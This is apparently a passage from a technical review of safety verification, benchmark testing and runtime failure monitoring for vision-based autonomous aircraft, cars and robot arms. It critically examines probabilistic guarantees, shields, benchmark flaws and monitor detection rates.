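A contract gives no guarantee once the network breaks it, and every real network probably will at some point. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates how likely an aircraft is to reach an unsafe state, given how often its network is wrong.

They replaced the camera and network in Boeing's TaxiNet with a table of probabilities based on 11,108 test images. The table below gives the results for the heading, which they divided into three ranges. An aircraft counts as straight if its heading is within about 12 degrees of the centreline.

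| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated to side A | Estimated to side B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| To side A | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| To side B | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

When the aircraft pointed to side B, the network classified it as pointing to the other side about one time in ten. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined this table, and a similar one for the offset, with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The program PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would ever stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The size of the table does not depend on the size of the network, so the method would also work for a perception network with billions of parameters.

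The team also modelled a guard that checks each image against rules extracted from the network, takes another image if the check fails, and stops the system after too many failures in a row. In the test set, 82.1% of images passed. If each new image passes independently at that rate, three failures in a row happen about 0.6% of the time. But consecutive images on a real taxiway look almost the same, so a puddle that causes one failure will often cause several.

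The errors in the table raise the same difficulty. PRISM draws a new random estimate at every step, as if each image were unrelated to the one before. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the test images are representative and independently drawn, and that conditions do not change over time. They also explored confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of images but not for conditions missing from those images.

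In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues dealt with one such change, in lighting, by splitting the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The team built a separate table of probabilities for each kind of lighting and calculated the risk that the distance or angle would become too large over two periods of 20 steps.

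| Lighting in the two periods | Aircraft starts centred and straight | Aircraft starts far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

These are worst-case figures. The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting as described, and the calculation assumes the remaining 10% falls wherever it does most harm. Separating the conditions matters because a single table, shown in the bottom row, gives a risk of 30.7%, which is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. A single table treats the light as if it changed at random from one image to the next.

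The method is compositional, meaning that engineers analyse each period once and then combine the results. They summarise each period by listing, for every starting position, the probability of an error and of each possible final position. Multiplying these summaries gives the corresponding probabilities for any fixed sequence of bright and dark periods.

If nobody knows the sequence in advance, engineers can still calculate an upper limit. They look for a range of starting conditions from which every kind of period has an error probability of at most ε, and after which the aircraft, if it has avoided an error, is back within that range. The probability of an error over k periods is then at most

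1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Watson and colleagues proved this for any mixture of bright and dark periods with ε at 0.306. The upper limit on the risk is then 52% after two periods and 84% after five, which is too high to justify operating the aircraft. For bright periods alone, they could use an ε of 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6% after ten periods. The true risk may be lower than these limits.

They also analysed a simulated racing car that estimates its position from 21 laser distances. If the car started in a good position, its worst-case risk was zero over four straight sections, 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. A designer could use these figures to permit clockwise circuits while working on the left turns.

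Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models are highly simplified. The model divides the taxiway into strips 3.2 metres wide and assumes that the network's errors follow the same pattern throughout each strip. It can't represent Boeing's requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, because the middle strip extends 1.6 metres to each side.

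A figure of 3% therefore means that a simplified aircraft has a 3% chance of an error if its estimates are drawn at random from the test results for bright images. For the figure to apply to a real aircraft, tests would have to show that the images represent the actual conditions and that errors don't persist from one image to the next more than they do in the model. Recordings of whole taxiing runs could test for persistence, because they show how long errors last.

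### Verifying only a small network

VLAs are too large for current verification tools, and their instructions and surroundings are too varied to sort into a small table. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a design that avoids verifying the large model by giving the final decision to a small network.

In one version, a VLA called SmolVLA, whose main part has about 256 million parameters, processes the camera image and the instruction. It passes 16 numbers, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, to the small network, which has two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives 11 distances from a laser scanner, and chooses whether the robot turns left, turns right or moves forward.

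The safety rules refer only to the laser distances. One rule forbids moving forward when the three central beams all measure 20 centimetres or less. The verifier checks whether the small network obeys the rules for every possible combination of the 16 numbers. Within the part of the input range that passes this check, the small network will not drive into a wall that the laser detects, even if the large model mistakes the wall for a doorway.

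Training rarely produces a network that obeys the rules everywhere, so FEARL also uses a shield, which replaces any action that would break a rule with a safe one before the robot carries it out. An ordinary shield checks every action, which can be slow. FEARL instead uses verification-guided shielding, a method that Corsi and others introduced in 2024. Before the robot runs, the verifier divides the range of possible inputs into a certified part and an uncertified part. While the robot is running, the shield checks only the actions chosen for inputs in the uncertified part.

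The table gives the results in simulation. "Violations" are collisions or crossings of a boundary.

| Task | Input range certified | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom large model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
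| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

Corsi and colleagues describe the losses in performance as small, which is fair for three of the tasks. But the SmolVLA version's success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, although the shield changed only about one action in 90. The version with the custom model lost only 1.8 percentage points, even though the verifier had certified less of its input range. The certified share is therefore a poor guide to how much the shield will reduce success.

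The paper also gives a formula for an upper limit on the loss, but the limit is too high to be useful here. The formula multiplies the highest possible score by the number of steps (up to 500), the uncertified share (0.088) and a factor of at least 1. At 500 steps, the limit is at least 44 times the highest possible score, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

Certification is also probabilistic. The verifier is designed to give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified range is unsafe. That percentage is measured over the range of possible inputs, but a robot spends its time in a small part of that range. If the SmolVLA robot spent all its time, evenly spread, in 1% of the input range, the unsafe inputs could all lie in that 1%, and the paper's limit on the rate of violations would rise to about 46%. The real rate is probably far lower, but the certificate doesn't establish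 that. Engineers would have to record which inputs the robot meets and check the network more closely on those inputs.

In 18 runs with the shield on, a real wheeled robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. With the shield off, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. When the position tracking system gave a wrong reading, the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles, because the safety rules used only the laser. The shield helped, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

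### What the safety sensors miss

The rules can protect the robot only from hazards that its safety sensors measure. In the outdoor task, the small network's only safety input is the robot's position and heading. The rules keep the robot away from the edges of its area, and the zero in the table means it never crossed them. The safety input does not show a person standing in the middle of the area, so the rules cannot make the robot avoid that person.

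Laser distances cover more hazards but still miss some. The 11 beams are 18 degrees apart, which leaves about 31 centimetres between them at a distance of 1 metre, enough for a table leg to fit. As written, the rule against moving forward applies only when all three central beams return short distances, so a leg that blocks only one of them doesn't trigger it. The scanner measures at a single height, so it can miss a tabletop above the beams. Corsi and colleagues note that the design doesn't cover hazards that depend on recognising something, such as a glass cup placed too close to the edge of a table.

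The rules can also conflict. If obstacles are within 20 centimetres on both the left and the right, the rules together forbid turning left, turning right and moving forward. The indoor robot has no action for stopping or reversing, so the shield has no action it can permit.

Tests of this design therefore have to show that the sensors detect the hazards at the site and that obeying the rules is enough to prevent a collision. Gibson's closed glass door would be a good first test. When a beam returns no valid reading, the real robot's software records the maximum distance of 3 metres. If the door reflects the beams away from the scanner, the safety rules will then allow the robot to drive forward.

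## How are these systems tested, and how much does a test show?

The usual score for an object detector combines the share of real objects it found with the share of its detections that were correct. A network that outputs only distances or a steering command has no detections to count, so engineers measure the error in its output, the effect of that error on the controller, or what happens when the robot acts on the output.

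### Errors that matter to the controller

An average error can hide bad conditions, as Watson and colleagues found when they separated TaxiNet's dark images from its bright ones. It can also hide how errors combine. In Julian and colleagues' taxiing controller, errors of e_d metres in the offset and e_θ degrees in the heading change the rudder command by

0.015e_d + 0.008e_θ.

If the network overestimates the offset by 1 metre and the heading by 1.9 degrees, the command is wrong by 0.030. If it makes the same offset error but underestimates the heading by 1.9 degrees, the two errors almost cancel and the aircraft steers correctly. The average errors are the same in both cases.

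Scores for object detectors have a similar weakness, because missing a car behind a fence lowers the score as much as missing one in the lane. In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed running a planner on the detector's output and again on the true objects, then scoring the detector by how much the planner's preferred paths differ. The same comparison works for affordance indicators. But the result holds only for the planner used. If that planner ignores cyclists, missing them would not lower the detector's score.

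Engineers can test an end-to-end policy by comparing the path it plans with the one a human driver took, or by letting it drive and counting collisions, lane departures and human takeovers. Comparing paths is much easier, and for several years it was the usual test in end-to-end driving research.

### Good scores without cameras

Much of that research used nuScenes, a collection of recorded street scenes. The planner receives the recorded sensor data and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The main score is the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took. A second score is the share of paths that would hit another road user.

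*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared camera-based planners with a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, turning and a driving command such as "turn left", with no camera images. The paper also tested a rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed, and added a score for how often a path crossed the edge of the road.

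| Planner | Uses cameras | Planner receives car's own motion | Path error | Hits road user | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

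On the two usual scores, the network that received no images of the road did about as well as VAD and UniAD. It did worse on the road-edge measure, where camera images help. When the team fed VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed value given to VAD, with the images unchanged, raised the error to 3.19 metres.

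One reason is that the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. Another is probably the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues illustrated with the dashboard lamp. If the recorded driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the car is already slowing, so a planner can continue braking without detecting the pedestrian.

Improving one score can worsen another. UniAD's optimisation step moves the planned path away from places UniAD predicts will be occupied. This cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. VAD scored best on road-edge crossings when Li and colleagues set its input speed to zero, because it then planned to stay almost still.

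Later benchmarks changed both the scenes and the scoring. NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues published in 2024, leaves out scenes in which keeping the same speed and direction works well. It simulates the planned path for four seconds and scores it on collisions, road departures, progress and comfort. A network without cameras scored about 66 out of 100, and good camera-based planners scored about 84. The other road users still follow the recording, and the planner receives no feedback on the consequences of its path.

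Bench2Drive, from the same year, is a closed-loop test in which the planner drives 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Each route is built around one situation, such as another car cutting in. A network without cameras completed none of the routes. UniAD completed only about 16%, even though its error on nuScenes was less than half a metre.

### Searching for failures on a runway

Closed-loop tests still have to include the conditions in which the robot fails. A scenario language lets engineers describe a family of situations by giving ranges and probabilities instead of fixed values. Software then picks individual cases and simulates them. Searching for cases in which the robot violates a requirement is called falsification.

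Fremont and colleagues applied this to TaxiNet using the scenario language Scenic and the testing toolkit VerifAI. Boeing supplied the network without telling the Berkeley researchers which images it had been trained on, so they did not know in advance where the gaps in its training data were. They varied the aircraft's position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, with its heading up to 30 degrees off. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

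For each run, the software recorded how far the aircraft was from breaking the requirement. If the rule is simply to stay within 1.5 metres, this margin is

ρ = 1.5 − largest distance from the line.

A run that strays 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 metres scores −2.5. A search program can use these scores to move towards failures even while every run is still passing.

In this case, random sampling was enough. Of more than 4,000 runs, only 55.2% met the requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Plotting the margin against each condition revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning. The aircraft also veered off at a point about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

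Failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the images were bright and sharp. The aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and clouds made it much fainter. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator and repeated the runs, the large swings in afternoon performance disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true values in the failed cases, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network and not the controller.

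Training a new network on the same number of images, drawn from the whole range of conditions, raised the pass rate to 82%. Spreading the training conditions more evenly gave a pass rate of 83% and cut departures from the runway to 0.6%. A network trained with more images from around the crossing and the start of the runway passed 86% of runs, but it still typically strayed several metres at the crossing and did worse than the other retrained networks elsewhere. When the researchers continued training the 82% network with extra images of the crossing, its pass rate fell to 73%. Fixing a known failure can therefore cause others, so engineers need to repeat the whole test after retraining.

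These percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose, so they aren't failure rates for real taxiing, where aircraft rarely start 8 metres off the line at 30 degrees. In the guided search, the software learned where failures occurred and soon chose about 79% of its starting points from the 200 metres around the crossing. This is a good way to find failures, but it makes the percentages even less representative of how common they are. The search also can't find a failure caused by something outside the scenario, such as a puddle.

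### Moving the objects on the table

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, is a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Its tests repeat the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' positions, and many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal or the surroundings. When they changed the positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of runs on any of the four sets of tasks. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

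The main position test makes objects swap places, though some accounts of these results refer to shifts of a few centimetres. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) measured the effect of distance by moving only the object that π0.5 had to pick up. The model's success rate fell from 100% to about 91% at 7 centimetres, 60% at 14 and 9% at 28. Zhou and colleagues report that success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 beyond 0.2 "units", which Singh and Kanjilal take to mean 14 centimetres, based on their reading of the files.

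*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found smaller losses from changes in layout. When the researchers added objects or shifted the target, most policies that had scored above 90% lost between 20 and 25 percentage points, and one lost 61. Moving the camera or the arm's starting position usually lowered scores more. π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera view and to 6.6% with a new starting position. The policies clearly depend too much on familiar positions, and Grant and colleagues offer their injection experiments as an explanation. But how badly the policies fail depends on what moves and how far.

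Several policies from autumn 2026 do much better when objects swap places. The results below are average success rates on LIBERO-PRO from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which introduces PatchWAM; *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026); *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026); and Singh and Kanjilal's paper.

| Policy | Objects swapped | New goal | New wording | New appearance |
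|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (2025) | 21% | 1% | 96% | 96% |
| PatchWAM | 9% | 5% | 97% | 81% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 42% | 48% | – | – |
| Reasoning model | 58% | 57% | 73% | 60% |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 59% | 52% | 93% | 72% |

A high score on the unchanged tasks, such as PatchWAM's 98.4% success rate, still doesn't mean a policy can cope when objects move. Despite their gains, the reasoning model and RageVLA both do worse than π0.5 when only the objects' appearance changes.

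RageVLA recognises objects with a detector, which gives its policy a list of objects and their positions. Its training data also puts nearly everything in new places. Singh and Kanjilal did not measure how much the list and the training data each helped. They showed that the policy uses the list by swapping the objects' positions in it, which cut success from 96.5% to 21.5% while the images stayed correct. The results are from a company testing its own model in simulation, and the detector recognises only LIBERO's objects.

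The best policies now score much higher on LIBERO-Plus than those of 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. π0.5 therefore looks robust on LIBERO-Plus but fragile on the other benchmark. According to *CaPtain* (2026), most policies keep 20% to 87% of their ordinary LIBERO success on LIBERO-Plus.

The benchmarks have faults too. In LIBERO-PRO, the usual software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which doesn't change when the goal does. A policy can therefore fail because it followed the old instruction. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent rerun in which π0.5's success with new goals rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction. *ELMO* (2026) notes that LIBERO-Plus instructions can contain stray labels, such as camera settings, and removes them before testing.

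Even an accurate success rate may not show why a policy succeeds. For example, a policy that always picks up the red block will pass any test that asks for the red block. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed each starting scene with a different target named each time. Ten policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, whereas choosing objects without regard to the instruction would have succeeded in 16%. An agent based on GPT-6 reached 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

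### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, engineers set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a perfect record would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance. For the FEARL robot's 18 trials without a collision, the exact formula gives a bound of 15.3% and the shortcut gives 16.7%. The shortcut becomes more accurate as n grows.

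Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, engineers need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Commoner events need far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, although a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate.

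All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Suppose the 18 robot trials had been six repeats of each of three room layouts, and the layout alone decided whether the robot collided. Only three trials would then be independent, and the upper bound would be 63%. Conditions matter too, since motorway miles provide little evidence about driving on city streets. The bound also applies only to the version tested, so engineers who retrain a network need a reason to count miles driven before the retraining. They can't get a valid bound by fixing failures and repeating the same trials until all of them pass.

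Small samples also make it hard to compare policies. If an arm succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With the 200 runs that Singh and Kanjilal used for each displacement, the uncertainty is at most 7 percentage points either way. But they trained their network only once, so this range doesn't include any variation between training runs.

### Checking the simulator

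Simulation can supply many more trials, including ones too dangerous to attempt on a road. It also provides exact true values and lets engineers change one thing at a time, as with the aircraft's shadow. But the 3/n formula then bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world, so a billion simulated miles without low sun provide no evidence about driving into low sun.

Some differences between a simulator and reality are easy to miss. Fremont and colleagues noticed that their flight simulator seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so they used only higher values. Otherwise they would have counted dry runs as tests in light rain.

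Engineers can check a simulator's images by photographing a real runway from known positions, recreating the same views in the simulator and comparing the network's errors on each pair. Comparing errors is more useful than judging whether the pictures look alike, because the network may respond to details that people overlook. This check doesn't cover tyres, brakes or the behaviour of other drivers, so engineers also need to run the same scenarios in simulation and in the real world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests of this kind, first in simulation and then with a real vehicle.

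Suppose a team runs 100 scenarios in simulation and then on a test track. Of the 50 that fail in simulation, 30 also fail on the track. The other 20 are false alarms, which mainly waste time. Of the 50 that pass in simulation, four fail on the track. These are more serious because a team relying on the simulator would have missed them. With a sample this small, the true share of simulated passes that would fail on the track could be as high as about 17%.

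For robot arms, researchers often check whether simulation ranks policies in the same order as real trials. SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests from 2024, was built for such comparisons. A simulator can rank policies correctly even if every success rate is 20 percentage points too high. Such a simulator is useful for choosing a policy but not for estimating its risk. Engineers have to repeat the checks for each new network, because it may depend on a detail, such as the texture of the asphalt, that the previous network did not use.

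## What can detect a perception failure while the robot is running?

Tests before deployment can't include every puddle, shadow and camera fault, so engineers also add runtime monitors, which raise an alarm during operation when something looks wrong. A monitor's detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs, or successful runs, that trigger one. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because one that always raises an alarm would detect every failure.

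### Unusual images and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection checks for inputs unlike the training data. The software measures a property of the image, or of the network activations it produces, and raises an alarm if the value falls outside the range seen in training. Cheng and colleagues' activation envelope is one such monitor.

An image classifier can label unfamiliar images correctly and misread familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened test photographs until they looked clearly different from the originals, and a classifier still labelled 80% of them correctly, compared with 94% before. They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the true labels. Even when the unfamiliar images showed things the classifier had no label for, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's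 errors in over half of the experiments, because those errors were on familiar images.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range the system was designed for. The second measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). The third compares activations near the network's output with those from correct detections in training. The network made errors on 20% of 2,212 simulated images. The table restates the results as shares of the wrong and correct answers.

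| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of all images at random would reject about 20% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. The first two monitors did barely better. The activation monitor was more selective but still missed four out of five errors.

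When Dario and colleagues added slight random noise to the images, the image-property monitor rejected almost all of them, although the network was still right on about 68%. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about one in six of those errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that measures of how unusual the input was gave almost no information about the planner's failures.

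### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If three networks estimate the gap ahead as 17, 18 and 19 metres, their average is probably close, but if they estimate 12, 25 and 41, at least two of them are badly wrong. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) describes a chemistry robot that acts on the average of its networks' outputs and uses their variance to decide when to switch to another policy.

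Flow-matching VLAs need a different measure, because a good policy may produce very different movements from different noise. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the directions that the networks output at the same point between noise and movement. For each pair of networks i and j, they average

τ/(1 − τ) × |vᵢ − vⱼ|²

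over the steps, where τ runs from 0 to 1 as in π0. With ten steps, the weight rises from 0 at the first to 9 at the last. Suppose every network has learned that the arm may pass a cup on either side. They will output similar directions at each point, so the score stays low even though the final movements vary.

Römer and colleagues report that this score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Overall accuracy combines missed failures with false alarms, so an operator can't tell from it how many of each to expect. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that disagreement within an ensemble, measured by its raw variance, did not separate successful from failed trials well.

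An ensemble misses errors that all its members share. If all the networks learned from recordings in which the dashboard lamp predicted braking, they may all make the same mistake and not brake for a pedestrian.

### Conflict with another sensor

A second sensor can reveal an error that all the camera networks share. In the earlier example of low winter sun, the camera network estimated an 18-metre gap as 45 metres. If a radar measured 18 metres, a monitor that allowed a difference of 5 metres would raise an alarm. The alarm would not show which reading was wrong, so the car would have to act on the shorter distance until the readings agreed again.

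This works only for quantities that both sensors measure. A radar can check a distance but not the colour of a traffic light. The position monitor in the table also uses separate sensors (satellite navigation and inertial), but it checks only whether the aircraft is where it should be. It doesn't compare the network's answer with where the runway should appear in the image, which may be why it caught so few errors. Two sensors can also fail together. For example, a camera and a laser scanner might both fail to detect Gibson's closed glass door.

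### Plans that change from moment to moment

A policy that outputs chunks of actions can be checked against its own previous plan. If it plans 50 actions and carries out 25 before planning again, the first 25 actions of the new plan cover the same period as the last 25 of the old one. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures the difference between these overlapping parts, adjusted for the arm's speed. A large difference suggests that the robot is behaving erratically.

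A consistency check misses an arm that moves steadily towards the wrong object, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* combines it with a vision-language model that monitors the robot's progress. On a box-closing task, the combination detected every failure, with false alarms on 13% of successful runs. The vision-language model needed video, because from still images it couldn't recognise the closed lids and reported failures that hadn't happened.

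A monitor can also compare a driving model's path with its stated reasoning. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), 9 of 100 test cases were unsafe. In two of those nine, the path matched the reasoning, so even a perfect consistency check would miss them. Only 27% of the cases that people judged inconsistent were unsafe.

### Predictors trained on failures

The monitors above mostly check for anything unusual, whereas a learned failure predictor is trained on examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, a small network that reads a VLA's activations at each step and outputs a failure score. For failed runs, its training data included only the steps before the failure, so that it would learn the warning signs rather than the appearance of the failure itself, such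 as a dropped bowl.

Each monitor's score is the share of failures it detected in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. A monitor that flagged runs at random as they started would score 20%. VLA-TuG scored 67% to 75% on simulated tasks it had trained on and 39% to 48% on new ones. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, which is little better than chance. STAC, which checks whether the robot's actions are consistent, scored 18% to 36% in the simulated tests. Gemini, an AI model, labelled the moment of each failure, so errors in those labels affect all the scores.

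Whether an operator can trust an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. If π is the share of runs that fail, β the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Suppose a monitor detects 60% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, 86% of its alarms are correct, compared with only 24% if one run in 20 fails. The same monitor's alarms therefore become less reliable as the robot improves.

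The same effect appears in driving. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor to predict whether a planned path would hit something, using the planner's activations and its forecasts of other vehicles. In simulated emergencies, where about half the plans led to a collision, the monitor caught half of those plans and 95% of its alarms were correct, which means it raised false alarms on about 3% of the safe plans. On ordinary recorded driving, 47% to 63% of its alarms were correct at the same detection rate. If the planner fails to detect a vehicle, it has no forecast for that vehicle, so the monitor may miss the danger too.

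### A margin from 99 errors

Most of these monitors output a score, and engineers have to set an upper limit for it. Conformal prediction calculates such limits from recorded data, and can also put a margin around a perception network's estimate.

Suppose engineers test a lane network on 99 images that it didn't train on and sort the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. They want a margin that covers the true offset at least 90% of the time. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the rank to use as

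k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where N is the number of errors, ε is the accepted rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.3 metres and the network's next estimate is 0.4, the predicted set runs from 0.1 to 0.7 metres.

When sorted among the other 99 errors, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network gets a wide margin. For 99% coverage, the engineers would need the largest of the 99 errors. For 99.5%, they would need a 100th error, so they would have to collect more data.

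The 90% is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the images are dark, the set could contain the truth in 95% of bright images but only 45% of dark ones.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new errors are equally likely to occur in any order. A robot can break this assumption through its own actions. Suppose the 99 images came from a human driver who kept to the middle of the lane, but the robot's controller lets the car drift towards the edge, where the network makes larger errors. The margin is still 0.3 metres, so the controller may correct too little, and the car may drift further, to positions where the camera's views are unlike any in the calibration images. Using consecutive images can also break the assumption, because at ten images a second all 99 errors could come from one short stretch of road.

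*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) scores each run by its highest smoothed value and sets the alarm threshold from successful runs. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that failures will be detected, because the calibration includes no failures. According to the paper, worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings weaken the guarantee on false alarms in operation.

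Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both false alarms and late or missed detections. Their procedure looks for a threshold that meets both limits and reports when there is none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. Where it found a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of those experiments, but standard conformal methods met it in at most 21%.

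### Choosing an action that is safe for the whole set

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use such sets to restrict a robot's actions. They tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft. They divided its position into five ranges and its heading into three, giving 15 possible states. For each image, conformal prediction returns a set of states instead of one. The shield permits an action (left, right or straight on) only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

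An action is acceptable in a state if, with perfect perception from then on, some controller could keep the risk of failure over the next few steps below a limit λ. If the set contains the true state, every permitted action meets that limit. But the stated rate at which the set contains the true state holds only for images like those in the calibration data, which came from randomly chosen positions. The shield changes where the robot goes, and so changes the images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues' guarantee does not account for this change, which they leave to future work.

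Their theorem about a whole journey assumes perfect perception, a safe start, and at least one permitted action at every step. Under those assumptions, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which has the same form as Watson and colleagues' limit. With λ at 0.1, the strictest value they tested, this limit is 41% after 5 steps and 96% after 30, so it guarantees little on a long journey. Imperfect perception adds to the risk. If each set has a 95% chance of containing the true state and misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 30 steps is 79%.

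In the experiments, the shield generally reduced failures compared with one that assumed perfect perception. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further, but the larger sets often left the robot with no permitted action, so it got stuck and completed fewer journeys.

### After the alarm

A robot needs a way to respond when it gets stuck or its monitor raises an alarm. Stopping works well for some robots. When Xiong and colleagues made UniAD brake to a stop after an alarm, collisions in the simulated emergencies fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. But those emergencies involved stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles, so the test is little guide to how often unnecessary braking would cause a rear-end collision. Stopping can be dangerous for other robots. A legged robot may fall if its motors stop mid-step, and an arm that freezes may be holding a pan over a flame.

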